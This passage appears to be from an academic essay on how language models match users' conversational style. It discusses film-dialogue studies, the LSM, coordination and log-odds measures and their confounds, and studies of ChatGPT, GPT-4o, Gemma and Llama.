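They collected scripts for 617 films and extracted 220,579 exchanges between pairs of characters. In one example, from *The Getaway* (1972), Doc says "At least you were outside" and Carol answers "It doesn't make much difference where you are". Both lines contain a quantifier, "least" and "much", although Carol could have said "It doesn't really matter". The researchers tested nine classes of function words using the same kind of measure as in the study of power. Characters coordinated with each other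 to a statistically significant degree on all nine.

A shared topic could have produced some of this similarity, so the researchers also compared lines with replies from later in the same conversation. Coordination was weaker there, sometimes much weaker, and it also fell when they shuffled the order of each character's lines. They then considered whether the writers were just echoing themselves, regardless of which character was speaking. If so, characters would have matched their own earlier lines no more than they matched other characters' lines, but they matched their own much more. Writers evidently keep their characters' voices distinct while letting one influence another.

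Some of the coordination varied with the characters' relationship. Characters of both sexes adapted their use of articles more to women than to men, and leads adapted theirs more to second-billed characters than the reverse. Other word classes showed different patterns, which the researchers declined to interpret. They also compared quarrelling and peaceful couples in romantic comedies, but with only 24 couples the differences were not statistically significant.

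Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee conclude that coordination has become so much a part of how people expect conversation to sound that writers reproduce it without receiving its social benefits. Writers probably don't do this on purpose, since a professor of acting and directing told the researchers that few screenwriters know about it. The researchers think coordination may have begun as a social strategy and turned into a reflex.

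Defenders of the copying explanation can use this result, because a language model, like a screenwriter, produces a plausible next line for a participant in a conversation and gains nothing from the other participant's approval. If knowing how dialogue usually goes is enough to make a screenwriter coordinate the characters' styles, it may be enough for a model too. Priming could also explain much of the coordination in both cases, since the writer has just written the line that the next character answers.

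Defenders of accommodation can reply that screenwriters know whom each character is talking to. Screenwriters learned how conversation sounds from real people, who matched each other's style for social ends, and they may also have learned when people do this. The variation in matching with characters' gender and billing suggests something like this, though it is hard to interpret. A model trained on dialogue could acquire the same knowledge and apply it to a real user, who can benefit from the result, unlike characters such as Doc and Carol.

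The film study weakens the inference that a model that matches its user must be seeking something for itself, but the functional claim never relied on that inference. The study doesn't show how much the screenwriters' coordination depended on their idea of the characters' relationship and how much on the previous line. The same question remains open for models. Twitter users coordinated more than film characters on all nine classes, which is consistent with real social stakes adding to a habit. But film dialogue is also more polished than tweets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those stakes.

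### How a model could acquire the behaviour

A model could learn to vary its matching by addressee just from predicting human dialogue. In a made-up example, lawyers use a conjunction 60% of the time when replying to a Justice who used one, and Justices use one 50% of the time when replying to a lawyer who did. If both situations are equally common, a model that ignores the speakers' roles does best by predicting 55% for each, which is slightly wrong in both cases. A model that uses the roles can predict both rates correctly and get a lower loss. Transcripts usually label the speakers, so the model has the information it needs to do this.

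A base model that learned to match style this way would show the behaviour without its social function, because its training would not depend on how its words affect a reader.

Training on human preferences could give style matching a social function if people prefer replies that match their own style, and there is some reason to think they would. Branigan and colleagues cite a study in which waitresses received larger tips when they repeated customers' orders exactly than when they paraphrased them. In another study they cite, callers rated a telephone system more highly when it adapted to their speed of speech. If people who rate chatbot replies react similarly, preference training would strengthen matching because of its effect on people, as the functional claim requires.

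The evidence for that last step is missing. Restaurant tips don't show what judges reward in a chatbot, and judges who rate replies to someone else's message aren't the people being addressed. Preference training also can't be the original source of matching, because base models already match closely. It could still have made matching more selective by reducing it in general and keeping it where users benefit. Comparing overall matching before and after training wouldn't reveal that selectivity.

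Developers can also ask for matching directly, with an instruction such as "match the user's tone" placed before the conversation. This gives the matching an explicit purpose, though the purpose is the developer's. Users of commercial chatbots usually don't see these instructions, so a conversation with such a chatbot is poor evidence of what the model learned in training. Developers can also increase matching without an instruction. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, increased it substantially with a method that constrains the model's word choice as it generates text. Matching produced this way could depend on the user's wording alone.

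### Social readings of chatbot data

Several researchers describe chatbots' style matching in social terms. Durandard and colleagues call it "a critical indicator of social attunement" and argue that a system needs it to emulate natural human communication. They cite studies in which co-workers whose function words matched liked each other more and couples whose function words matched had more stable relationships. They measured less matching in chatbots than is usual between people, and they treat this as a shortcoming to fix. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) studied 1,319 conversations between users and GPT-4o. They describe the model's adaptation in function words as accommodation and report that it was strongest at the first turn.

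Both studies measure how often words occur and take their social interpretation from research on people. That interpretation is justified only if matching has the same causes in models as in people. Matching function words may indicate rapport between two people because people who get along pay closer attention to each other. A model that matches for some other reason would produce the same measurements without any rapport.

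Neuperti proposes using conversations between people as a baseline for conversations between people and chatbots in which neither side knows what the other is. This would show whether a chatbot matches its partner's style as much as a person does. But a model could reach the human level by coincidence while only copying, or exceed it while accommodating. Neuperti adds that the answer matters outside the laboratory, because chatbots' way of speaking may become entrenched if users adapt to them and they don't adapt back, and chatbots that accommodate effectively are much easier to misuse.

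### Copying as a means of accommodation

Evidence that models copy tokens would not count against accommodation if copying were how they accommodate. Suppose a user who is having trouble with a router calls it "the wifi box", and the chatbot answers "unplug the wifi box and wait ten seconds". Once the reply has reached "wifi", an induction head can supply "box" by copying the word that followed "wifi" in the user's message. This copying also serves the function of accommodation, because it gives the user instructions in a term they are certain to understand.

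This argument shows that the two explanations are compatible, but it isn't evidence for accommodation. It applies equally to every token an induction head copies, so it needs further support. We already know that induction heads exist because repetition helps predict text. Anyone who claims that they also serve the user has to show a difference that this doesn't explain.

In the router example, suppose a network engineer sends exactly the same message as the novice, including the phrase "the wifi box". If the chatbot says "wifi box" to both users, copying alone would explain the replies. If it says "wifi box" to the novice and "router" to the engineer, its copying depends on the addressee, as we would expect if it accommodates users in order to be understood. Researchers could then disable the induction heads. If the difference between the replies disappeared, the heads would be part of how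 the model accommodates. If the difference remained, the model would be accommodating by some other route, which is possible because the heads most responsible for agreement with users in one Llama model were not induction heads.

Even a clear difference would show only that the model responds to the addressee. To show that the behaviour has a function for users, researchers would also need to find that preference training strengthened it, and that the people judging the replies preferred them because they were adjusted to the reader.

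## How style matching is scored, and why a score does not reveal its cause

Testing either explanation requires measuring how closely a reply matches its user's language, and there are many ways to do this. In *Coordinating Chaos*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025) counted 25 measures of matching between people, whereas an earlier comparison by Xu and Reitter covered three. Most of the 25 measure proximity, which is how similar two speakers' language is. Fewer measure synchrony, which is whether one speaker departs from their usual habits when the other does. A chatbot can score high on one kind of measure and low on the other in the same conversation.

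### The LSM score

The Language Style Matching score, or LSM score, measures proximity. For one category of function words, such as pronouns, the formula is

$$\text{LSM} = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where *a* is the share of one speaker's words that belong to the category and *b* is the other speaker's share. Equal shares give a score of 1. If only one speaker uses the category, the score is 0. Researchers calculate this for each category and average the results.

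The categories usually come from the word lists of LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a text-analysis program. Durandard and colleagues average the scores for eight of them: adverbs, articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, impersonal pronouns, negations, personal pronouns and prepositions. Blevins and colleagues add quantifiers. They also apply the formula to message length, where *a* and *b* are the lengths of the two messages.

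Suppose a user's messages alternate between 8% and 16% pronouns by word count. One chatbot always uses 12%. Another uses few pronouns overall, but its rate rises and falls with the user's.

| User's rate | Fixed chatbot | Its score | Responsive chatbot | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12% | 0.80 | 4% | 0.67 |
| 16% | 12% | 0.86 | 6% | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.83 | | 0.61 |

The chatbot that ignores the user gets the higher score because the LSM score depends on how close the two rates are, not on whether one changes in response to the other. If this chatbot scored equally well in the other categories, it would reach the bottom of the 0.83 to 0.94 range that Durandard and colleagues quote for most human conversations.

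Researchers can also pool all of a speaker's messages before calculating the score, as Durandard and colleagues do in most of their analyses. Pooling makes the problem worse here. If all the messages are equally long, the user and the fixed chatbot both average 12%, so the fixed chatbot now scores a perfect 1. The responsive chatbot averages 5% and scores 0.59. Shuffling the replies or swapping the two speakers would not change a pooled score, so it can't show who adjusted to whom.

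Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank (2016), in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*, describe a more extreme case. One person uses a certain kind of word in about half of their messages, and their partner uses it only when replying to the other half. Both use it about equally often, so the LSM score is close to 1, even though the partner never uses it in reply to a message that contains it.

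Doyle and colleagues also simulated conversations in which all the speakers had the same usual rate for a word, but repliers followed or avoided their partner's use of it to different degrees. The LSM score was highest when repliers didn't respond to their partners at all, because any response moved their rate away from the one they already shared. The researchers conclude that the score measures homophily, the similarity between people that exists before they start talking.

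### The coordination score

The coordination score comes closer to measuring responsiveness. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Gamon and Dumais (2011), in *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media*, introduced it to study conversations on Twitter. They recorded only whether a message contained at least one word from a category, and calculated

$$P(\text{reply has the feature} \mid \text{partner used it}) - P(\text{reply has the feature})$$

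Suppose a user sends a chatbot 1,000 messages, and 200 of them contain a negation such as "not" or "never". The chatbot uses a negation in 90 of its replies to those 200 messages and in 160 of its replies to the other 800. That is 45% of its replies to messages with a negation, and 25% of all its replies (250 out of 1,000). The coordination score is the difference between the two rates, 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20.

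A score of zero would mean the user's negations made no difference, and a negative score would mean the chatbot used fewer negations after the user used one. The contrary partner whom Doyle and colleagues describe scores about −0.5 on this measure, although its LSM score was close to 1.

The score is directional, measuring how well the reply matches the partner's message. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee give this as a reason for preferring it to an ordinary correlation, which would treat the following two cases alike. If someone uses an article and the reply has none, the replier has failed to match. If someone just says "What?" and the reply has an article, the researchers don't want to count that as an equal failure, since a short question shouldn't stop the other person from using articles.

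It also matters that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues calculated the score separately for each pair of people before averaging, because pooling the pairs can produce a positive score even when nobody is adjusting to anybody. Suppose that half the pairs of friends on a social network write "lol" in every message and the other half never write it, because people befriend others who write as they do. Within each pair that uses "lol", the score is zero. If researchers pool all the pairs, a reply to a message with "lol" is certain to contain it, compared with 50% of replies overall, so the score is 0.50.

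The Twitter study distinguishes coordination from "stylistic cohesion", the general tendency of messages in a conversation to resemble each other. It measures cohesion by comparing real exchanges with tweets paired at random. Cohesion may come from people adjusting to each other or just from similar people talking to each other. The coordination score within a pair rules out the second explanation, provided that the pair's habits stay the same throughout.

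But calculating it requires a lot of text from each pair. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues excluded pairs with fewer than 10 messages for calculating either proportion, and many chatbot conversations are shorter than that. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) used ChatGPT conversations of two to ten exchanges and describes averaging the score across all turns in the sample. If the chatbot's usual rate also comes from the whole sample, differences between conversations can raise the score, as they did with "lol". This would affect nouns most, because a noun such as "function" appears often on both sides of a conversation about programming and rarely in one about cooking.

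### Three causes of the same score

In the example with 1,000 messages, the chatbot used a negation in 20% of its replies when the user hadn't. At that rate, 40 of its 200 replies to negated messages would have contained one. The score comes from the 50 extra replies, and at least three things could have produced them:

- Copying: the user writes "the app does not open", and the chatbot answers "If the app does not open, restart the phone". The word "not" became more likely because it had already followed "does".
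- Answering the question: the user asks which pans don't work on an induction hob, and the chatbot answers "Copper and glass pans won't heat up". An accurate answer is likely to contain a negation, whoever is asking.
- Accommodation: a frustrated user writes "I can't get this to work", and the chatbot begins with "You haven't done anything wrong" to reassure them. It would leave that sentence out for a technician who was running a test.

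The score is 0.20 whether one of these three causes accounts for all 50 extra replies or a mixture of them does. Collecting a million messages instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which causes produced the extra replies.

The score is hard to interpret partly because it counts categories of words. Doyle and colleagues count a message containing "an" and a reply containing "the" as matching, because both contain an article. The score therefore combines exact repetition with the use of a different word of the same kind. Researchers could separate those by checking which of the 50 replies repeat the user's exact negation word, but that wouldn't completely separate copying from the other two causes. A chatbot may also repeat a user's "not" to reassure them or simply to answer them.

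The example resembles real data. Blevins reports a coordination score of 0.213 for ChatGPT on negations, compared with 0.081 for its users. People often go to a chatbot because something doesn't work, so some of ChatGPT's score may come from answering the question.

### Overlap and novelty

The simplest measures count shared words. The overlap share is the proportion of the different words in a reply that also appear in the message it answers:

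$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W_{\text{reply}} \cap W_{\text{message}}|}{|W_{\text{reply}}|}$$

Each *W* is the set of distinct words in that text. Novelty is the proportion of words that are new, so it equals one minus the overlap. Blevins and colleagues describe "token novelty" as the percentage of new tokens, but their printed formula calculates the overlap instead. Their description fits how they interpret the results, since they treat lower novelty as closer matching.

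The reply about the wool rug contains 19 different words if "don't" counts as one. Ten of them also appear in the question: "hey", "lol", "get", "red", "wine", "out", "of", "a", "wool" and "rug". The overlap is 10/19, or 53%, and the novelty is 47%.

Overlap can overstate copying, because many of the shared words would probably have appeared anyway. Most English replies of that length contain "a", and the shared topic is enough to explain "rug". Overlap also depends on the reply's length. If the chatbot had added 100 different new words about stain removal, the overlap would have fallen from 53% to 8%, even though the reply would still contain all the same shared words.

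Another measure of shared words, local linguistic alignment, tries to allow for length by dividing the number of repeated words by the length of the message multiplied by the length of the reply. Doyle and colleagues point out that this limits the score to one divided by the length of the message, so a reply to a five-word message can reach 0.20 but a reply to a twenty-word message can't exceed 0.05. The measure also doesn't subtract a usual rate, so two people who happen to have similar vocabularies can score high without adjusting to each other.

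### Topic

Counting function words removes much of the influence of topic, but not all of it. Someone who asks what to buy for their mother will probably get a reply containing "she" or "her", and a request for a comparison is likely to get one containing "but" or "than". A word's meaning can also reduce matching. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found coordination on all of their 14 main categories except second-person pronouns. They consider this exception natural because "you" refers to a different person when the other speaker says it. Similarly, a user who writes "I" will often get an answer containing "you".

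As one baseline, Blevins and colleagues replaced each reply with a random utterance from a random conversation in the same dataset and scored it against the user's message. This shows how much any two utterances in the dataset resemble each other. But the random utterance is usually about something else, so a real reply can still score higher because it is on the same subject as the message.

The film study did better at holding the general subject roughly constant, by comparing lines with replies from later in the same conversation, though Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee admit that even neighbouring lines may be on different subjects. This method works less well for chatbots, because a user may ask about pans in one message and about cleaning the hob in the next. The later reply then answers a different question, so the first reply may resemble the first message more closely only because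 it answers that message.

A human reply to the same line is a better control for this. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's reply with what the person in the original dialogue had said at that point. If the line calls for a negation or a name, it does so for both the person and the model.

The comparison between model and person is cleanest for the first reply, at the sixth turn, because both had the same context. After that, the model wrote every second turn with its own earlier replies in the context, while the other speaker's lines stayed unchanged. By the eighth turn, it was therefore answering a line written in response to the person's reply rather than its own.

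Even for the first reply, the human baseline includes any matching the person did, so a model's distance from that baseline doesn't show why the model matches.

### Message length

A longer message is more likely to contain any given feature. If long messages tend to get long replies, the coordination score can be positive even when the user's word choice has no effect on the chatbot's.

Suppose a user writes equal numbers of short and long messages, and 10% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones contain a negation. The chatbot answers short messages briefly and long ones at length. A negation appears in 10% of its short replies and 50% of its long ones, whether or not the user's message contains one. Overall, 30% of its replies contain a negation. But most of the user's negations are in long messages, which get long replies, so 43% of the replies to messages with a negation also contain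 one. The coordination score is the difference, 0.13. If it were calculated for only the short messages or only the long ones, it would be zero.

Litterer and colleagues recommend a regression that deals with this. It predicts whether a reply contains a feature from whether the partner's message did, and it can control for the length of both. With those controls, it in effect compares exchanges of similar length to see whether replies are more likely to contain the feature when the partner's message does.

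Such choices have changed the results of studies of people. Litterer and colleagues report that replications using different models have reversed earlier findings linking coordination to power. The results on Wikipedia editors and Supreme Court lawyers may have the same problem, because they are based on the coordination score, which does not control for length.

Length affects the LSM score too. According to Litterer and colleagues, Arnet and colleagues found that utterances with about the same true level of coordination could score up to 0.15 apart because of length alone. Output limits can also restrict how closely a model matches its partner. Blevins and colleagues capped the models' replies at 40 tokens, but the average turn in their radio interviews was longer, so the models could not match the length of many turns.

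Controlling for length removes some of the style matching a study is trying to measure, because chatbots can match length too. A brief answer to a brief message may be pattern continuation or a considerate response to someone in a hurry, and a regression that holds length constant excludes both.

### Common features

A feature that appears in 97% of replies can't have a coordination score above 0.03, because even a rate of 100% after the partner uses it would be only 3 percentage points higher. Long replies almost always contain a preposition, so a chatbot that writes long replies will seem to coordinate very little on prepositions. ChatGPT's score for prepositions in Blevins was 0.022, about a tenth of its score for negations, and this limit may explain some of the difference.

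The partner's habits matter as well. Doyle and colleagues show that the coordination score can be rewritten as

$$(1-p)(q_1-q_0)$$

where *p* is how often the partner uses the feature, *q*₁ is how often the replier uses it after the partner has, and *q*₀ is how often the replier uses it after the partner hasn't. In the earlier example, this gives 0.8 × (0.45 − 0.20), which is 0.20 again. If the same user had put a negation in half of their messages and the chatbot had responded in exactly the same way, the score would have been 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.13.

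This complicates comparisons between a chatbot and its users. Suppose that 20% of a user's short messages and 60% of a chatbot's long replies contain a negation. Suppose also that each side is 25 percentage points more likely to use a negation after a message with one than after a message without one. The chatbot's score is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20, and the user's is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10. The chatbot appears to coordinate twice as much only because more of its messages contain negations, so the user replies to fewer messages without one.

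Doyle and colleagues propose measuring the change in log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Odds have no upper limit, so they can rise even for a very common feature. In the negation example, the log-odds that a reply contains a negation are about 1.19 higher when the user's message contains one. That difference stays the same however often the user negates.

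The method also pulls the estimates for pairs with little data towards the group average. In a test with 500 simulated pairs who exchanged five messages and replies on average, its estimates were consistent for features that appeared in 10% to 90% of messages, unlike those from the coordination score.

Doyle and colleagues reached different conclusions about power on Twitter depending on which measure they used. They found no sign in the coordination scores that people matched a user's style more closely when that user had far more followers, and in one of the 14 categories people matched such users less. They did detect an effect of power when they used the log-odds measure.

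Log-odds estimates are still unreliable when few replies lack the feature. Suppose a chatbot uses a preposition in 198 of its 200 replies to messages that contain one and in 772 of its 800 other replies. The log-odds rise by about 1.28, slightly more than for the negations, although the coordination score is only 0.02. But only two replies in the first group lack a preposition. If four did, the rise would be about 0.58.

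### Rare features

Rare words cause the opposite problem, especially for the LSM score. If neither speaker uses a category, the formula requires dividing zero by zero. Durandard and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.0001 to the denominator, which makes the score for that category exactly 1. Two short messages without negations therefore count as a perfect match on negations. Adding a "not" to one of them lowers that score almost to 0 and the average over eight categories by about 0.12. A Llama model seemed to match quantifiers so well mostly because neither side was using any.

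A one-word difference also lowers the score more when the words are rare. In two messages of equal length, one negation against two gives a score of 0.67, while ten prepositions against eleven gives 0.95. Durandard and colleagues found that the categories with the lowest LSM scores tended to be the rarest, and they cite this effect as a reason for caution. Pooling a whole conversation makes the rates more stable but discards the order of the turns.

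The coordination score does not treat two people as matching when neither uses a feature, because its first term counts only replies to messages in which the partner used it. If the feature is rare, there may be few such messages. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had too little data to test fillers such as "blah", even with 215,000 conversations.

### A shared default style

*Investigating the Sources of Linguistic Alignment in Conversation* (Doyle and Frank, 2016) defines linguistic alignment as changes in word choice that depend on other people's choices. A chatbot with a fixed style makes no such changes, but it can still score higher on style matching than a baseline of random utterances.

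Suppose the messages in a dataset are 4, 12 or 20 words long, in equal numbers, and a chatbot always writes 12 words. Its LSM scores for length are 0.50, 1 and 0.75 respectively, which average 0.75. A random utterance from the dataset scores only 0.69 on average, because sometimes a 4-word message is paired with a 20-word one. The chatbot beats this baseline just by always writing messages of middling length, so a significant advantage over random human utterances doesn't show that a model adapts to its user.

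A better baseline for this purpose is the same model's replies in other conversations. The fixed chatbot writes 12 words there too, so those replies also score 0.75 and its advantage over the baseline disappears. A human reply at the same point in the conversation wouldn't solve the problem, because a person and a model can have different default styles, which would affect the difference between their scores.

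Replies from other conversations usually answer different questions, so researchers also need to choose conversations on similar subjects and compare replies of similar length. If a model's reply still resembles its user's message more than those other replies do, the model has converged on the user's style, whatever the cause.

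## What measurements of language models have found

Researchers have measured style matching in language models in two settings. In one, a model takes over one side of an existing dialogue between people, so researchers can compare its replies with those of the person it replaced. In the other, they analyse logs of real conversations between users and chatbots.

### Taking over one side of a dialogue

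Blevins and colleagues tested sixteen models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. These were four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Meta's Llama 3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The English dialogues came from everyday conversations by language learners (DailyDialog), film scripts, and interviews from the American radio network NPR.

The researchers scored how closely each model's replies matched the style of the previous turn, and compared these scores with those of random utterances and the original human replies. They tested 16 models on three collections, which gives 48 cases. The table shows how often the models matched significantly more closely than each baseline.

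| Measure | Closer than a random utterance | Closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 81% of cases | 63% |
| Function words, by category | 38% to 88% | 10% to 56% |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Reused tokens | 85% | 79% |

Among function words, the models did worst against random utterances on conjunctions and best on personal pronouns. When the researchers averaged all nine categories, the models scored above the random utterances in 44 of the 48 cases. The four exceptions all involved instruction-tuned models.

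In the film scripts, human replies matched the previous line significantly better than random lines did on only one of the nine categories of function words, auxiliary verbs, compared with eight in the interviews. A model can therefore match more closely than people do in film dialogue without matching very closely.

The length results may also be unreliable, because the paper lists the same sixteen length scores, to five decimal places, for the radio interviews and the film scripts. One of the two lists is almost certainly a mistake, and if the mistake affected the analysis too, the shares for length are wrong.

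### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction-tuned models generally matched less than base models, most consistently in the tokens they reused. In all 24 comparisons of a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same collection, the base model reused more of the previous turn. In the interviews, 44% of the smallest Gemma base model's tokens were new, compared with 65% for its instruction-tuned version and 59% for people. Differences in length may explain some of this gap.

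The gap in function words is less consistent across datasets. Base models scored higher than their instruction-tuned versions in all sixteen pairs from the everyday conversations and film scripts, but in the interviews the instruction-tuned version scored slightly higher in seven of the eight pairs.

Proper nouns show the opposite pattern, with the instruction-tuned version repeating more of them than the base version in all 24 pairs. In the everyday conversations, proper-noun overlap with the previous turn was 2.0% for the largest Gemma base model, 6.7% for its instruction-tuned version, and 1.5% for people. In the interviews, overlap was 26% for people, higher than for most models, but tuning still increased the models' overlap.

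Blevins and colleagues suggest that base models reuse more tokens because their training rewards a close fit to the input, while instruction tuning encourages models to add new information. This could explain both results, since a reply that adds information about a person or place will often include the name. Token copying best explains exact matches like these repeated names. Tuning therefore seems to reduce some kinds of repetition and increase others.

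The prompts may have widened the gap. The paper's example labels the two speakers as a user and an assistant. A base model can continue such a text as a transcript. An instruction-tuned model has learned to behave in a particular way as the assistant, so it may have answered partly as a chatbot even when it was playing a character in a film.

### Default habits that look like matching

Some of the apparent matching comes from how often a model uses a type of word regardless of whom it is talking to. The largest Llama base model had a language style matching (LSM) score of 0.69 for quantifiers in the everyday conversations, compared with 0.59 for people. In one of these dialogues, a customer says "I will take ten." The person replies "Do you want to add some baby's breath for that?" and the model replies "Do you want them delivered?" Neither the customer nor the model uses a quantifier, so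 the model's reply counts as a perfect match, while the person's reply counts as a failure to match because it contains "some".

This model used few quantifiers whether or not the previous turn contained one. It fell short of the human rate by 28.6% after turns with a quantifier and by 24.1% after turns without one. Only about 27% of the human utterances contained a quantifier.

Instruction-tuned models used too many conjunctions. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma used more conjunctions than the person in 47% of its replies, and more than the base model in 59%. For example, when told where the medicine is in a shop, the base model answers "Thank you," while the instruction-tuned version answers "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The "And" lowers the instruction-tuned model's score because the previous turn had no conjunction.

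The gap in function words between base and instruction-tuned models doesn't necessarily mean that base models respond more to their partner. They may just use fewer of the words that people use occasionally. The sampling settings may have contributed, because Blevins and colleagues made all the models favour their most likely tokens, which tends to make less common words rarer.

### Model size

Blevins and colleagues state in their abstract that larger models match style less than smaller ones do, but the evidence is weak. They calculated 24 correlations between size and matching, each across eight models, and none was statistically significant. The clearest decline is among the instruction-tuned Gemma models, whose average score for function words in the everyday conversations fell from 0.57 at 1 billion parameters to 0.49 at 27 billion.

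Durandard and colleagues also found no sign that matching improves with model size. When instruction-tuned models continued 571 excerpts from novels, the larger models tended to score slightly lower. Average LSM scores ranged from 81.6% for a mid-sized Llama 2 model to 77.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The researchers suggest that larger instruction-tuned models may have a stronger style of their own and be less flexible, but they did not test this.

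Scores on the novel excerpts were well above those that Durandard and colleagues found in real chatbot conversations, which averaged below 70% for nearly every model. The models matched style more closely when they were continuing a text and had no user to adjust to. This is what we would expect if the models were continuing patterns in the text, but word rates are also steadier in long literary passages than in chat messages, which would raise the scores whatever the cause.

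### Which speaker the models follow

On most measures, the models' first replies were closer to the earlier turns of the speaker they had replaced than to the partner's. Blevins and colleagues found the same pattern in the original human replies. They leave open whether models keep the two speakers apart when they have no existing person to imitate. In a chatbot conversation, the earlier turns in the model's role are its own replies. If the model follows those replies most closely, the style of its first reply will tend to persist, and the user's style will influence it less than it would influence a model that weighed all the text equally.

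### Two readings of the same ChatGPT logs

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to be recorded. Two studies of it seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Durandard and colleagues analysed 29,037 English conversations in which every message had at least twenty words. The average language style matching (LSM) score was 68.2% for versions of GPT-4 and 68.5% for versions of GPT-3.5. Both figures fall below the usual range for human conversations (83% to 94%) and even the range for texts that aren't conversations (75% to 88%). The researchers conclude that the models match style less than people do.

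Blevins measured how closely ChatGPT and its users matched each other's words in 5,000 English conversations and about 30,000 in seven other languages. In English, ChatGPT's average coordination score for function words was 0.068, and its users' was 0.035. On the same measure, people scored 0.036 in everyday dialogues with each other and about 0.02 in technical support chats. For nouns, ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT matches its partner far more than people do.

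The two results are compatible because the LSM score measures similarity and the coordination score measures responsiveness. If negations make up 2% of a user's words and 1% of a chatbot's, the LSM score for negations is 0.67, close to the average in WildChat. The same chatbot might use a negation in 60% of its replies to messages that contain one and in 50% of its replies overall, which would give it a coordination score of 0.10, higher than most people's. ChatGPT's style could therefore be quite unlike its users' and still shift in response to what they write.

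Each conclusion also depends on its human comparison. The human ranges don't come from people doing what ChatGPT does in these logs, such as writing code or essays on request, and Durandard and colleagues warn that absolute LSM scores depend on the setting. They also didn't score users' messages against replies from other conversations, so we can't tell how much of the 68% would appear between unrelated messages and replies. The human dialogues that Blevins used also differ from most requests to a chatbot, and topic and message length can raise the coordination score.

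The noun result is particularly hard to separate from the effect of topic. Blevins tracked the 100 most frequent nouns, where possible keeping only those with a synonym, so that each would represent a choice of word. But the topic often rules out the synonym, as "purpose" would be wrong in an answer about a function in a program. People in the technical support chats also shared technical topics, yet scored only about 0.10. This suggests that ChatGPT does repeat nouns unusually often, but its replies are also much more likely to be complete answers, which may explain some of the difference.

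The gap between ChatGPT and its users appeared in all eight languages. ChatGPT's scores for function words were between 95% and 213% higher than its users', and its scores for nouns were more than three times as high. The cause of the gap is therefore not specific to English, but questions differ from answers in every language, so this doesn't rule out the confounds.

### GPT-4o and the missing baseline

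*Who Accommodates Whom?* compares GPT-4o's replies both with the user's preceding message and with a random message from another user, which the LSM study did not do. It describes each message by its rates of ten categories of function words. Its English conversations also came from WildChat, and each had at least five exchanges.

On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's replies were closer to their own user's messages by 0.068, and users' messages were closer to their own chatbot's replies by 0.037. Blevins also reports a figure of 0.068, but the match is a coincidence because that figure is a difference in probability.

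The other users' messages were not on the same topic, so the gap reflects both responsiveness and subject matter. It was largest for prepositions and articles, which the researchers link to topic. The results for users also suggest that topic contributes. Users were closer to their own chatbot by 0.055 in conversations about programming, but by only 0.018 in a mixed group that included casual exchanges and role-play.

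Measured the same way, people in 500 telephone conversations were less similar to their own partner than to random speakers, by 0.031. When one person tells a story and the other says "right" or "yeah", their word rates differ because of their roles. The measure can miss human accommodation when roles differ this much, so GPT-4o's positive score is not evidence that it accommodates more than people do.

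### Divergence in Chinese conversations

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026), a conference abstract, covers 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that meaning converged in about 77% of cases and language diverged in about 57%, with the AI side leading the accommodation.

It is plausible that chatbots match their users in meaning but not in style, because a useful answer has to concern what the user asked about but can be in the chatbot's own style. This also fits ChatGPT's low LSM scores. But the abstract doesn't state which models the users had, how the researchers measured language, or what baseline defines divergence. The result could mean that chatbots moved away from their users' style, or only that the styles differed from the start. It does show, in a large sample, that matching in meaning can occur without matching in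 style. It doesn't contradict the coordination scores, which Blevins found to be higher for ChatGPT than for its users in Chinese too.

### Does matching grow during a conversation?

Most of the evidence shows no increase in matching over a conversation, though an increase might be expected if the chatbot were learning about its user. Durandard and colleagues found that LSM scores fell slightly from the first exchange to the second and then stayed level. In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, the gap for GPT-4o's first reply was 0.171, but it averaged 0.068 over the next ten replies, with no trend. Blevins ran 32 tests for trends across languages, speakers and kinds of words, and ten showed significant trends, some upwards and some downwards.

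The strong effect in the first reply may reflect how people use chatbots. An opening message often describes a whole task, while a later one may just say "make it shorter". Hidden instructions or memory settings, which the logs don't record, might also have amplified the effect, according to the GPT-4o study.

Chang and Wang (2025), however, report in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* that matching grew over the conversation in 58 of 98 categories of words. They analysed conversations between models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 and 1,500 people born in many countries. But they counted a category as converging if its trend was above the average for all categories. Even if matching declined in every category, those with the slowest decline would count as converging. Their result therefore shows that some kinds of words moved differently from others, but not that matching grew overall.

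A flat trend is hard to use as evidence for either explanation. A model that estimates who its user is might form most of that estimate from the first message. If the model instead continues patterns in the conversation, each turn adds more of the user's text but also more of its own. In the GPT-4o logs, half of the users' messages had 18 tokens or fewer, while the model's median reply had 271, so most of the text in a typical conversation is already in the model's own style.

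### Newer models, stage by stage

The WildChat studies cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They also can't separate the effects of base training from those of later training, because OpenAI did not release the base models.

Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, tested newer models and followed the effect of training in more detail. Developers typically turn a base model into an assistant in stages. They first train it on example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then train it to favour one of two replies over the other, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some then add reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The study covered ten series of open models, including OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion parameters, whose developers had released the intermediate versions.

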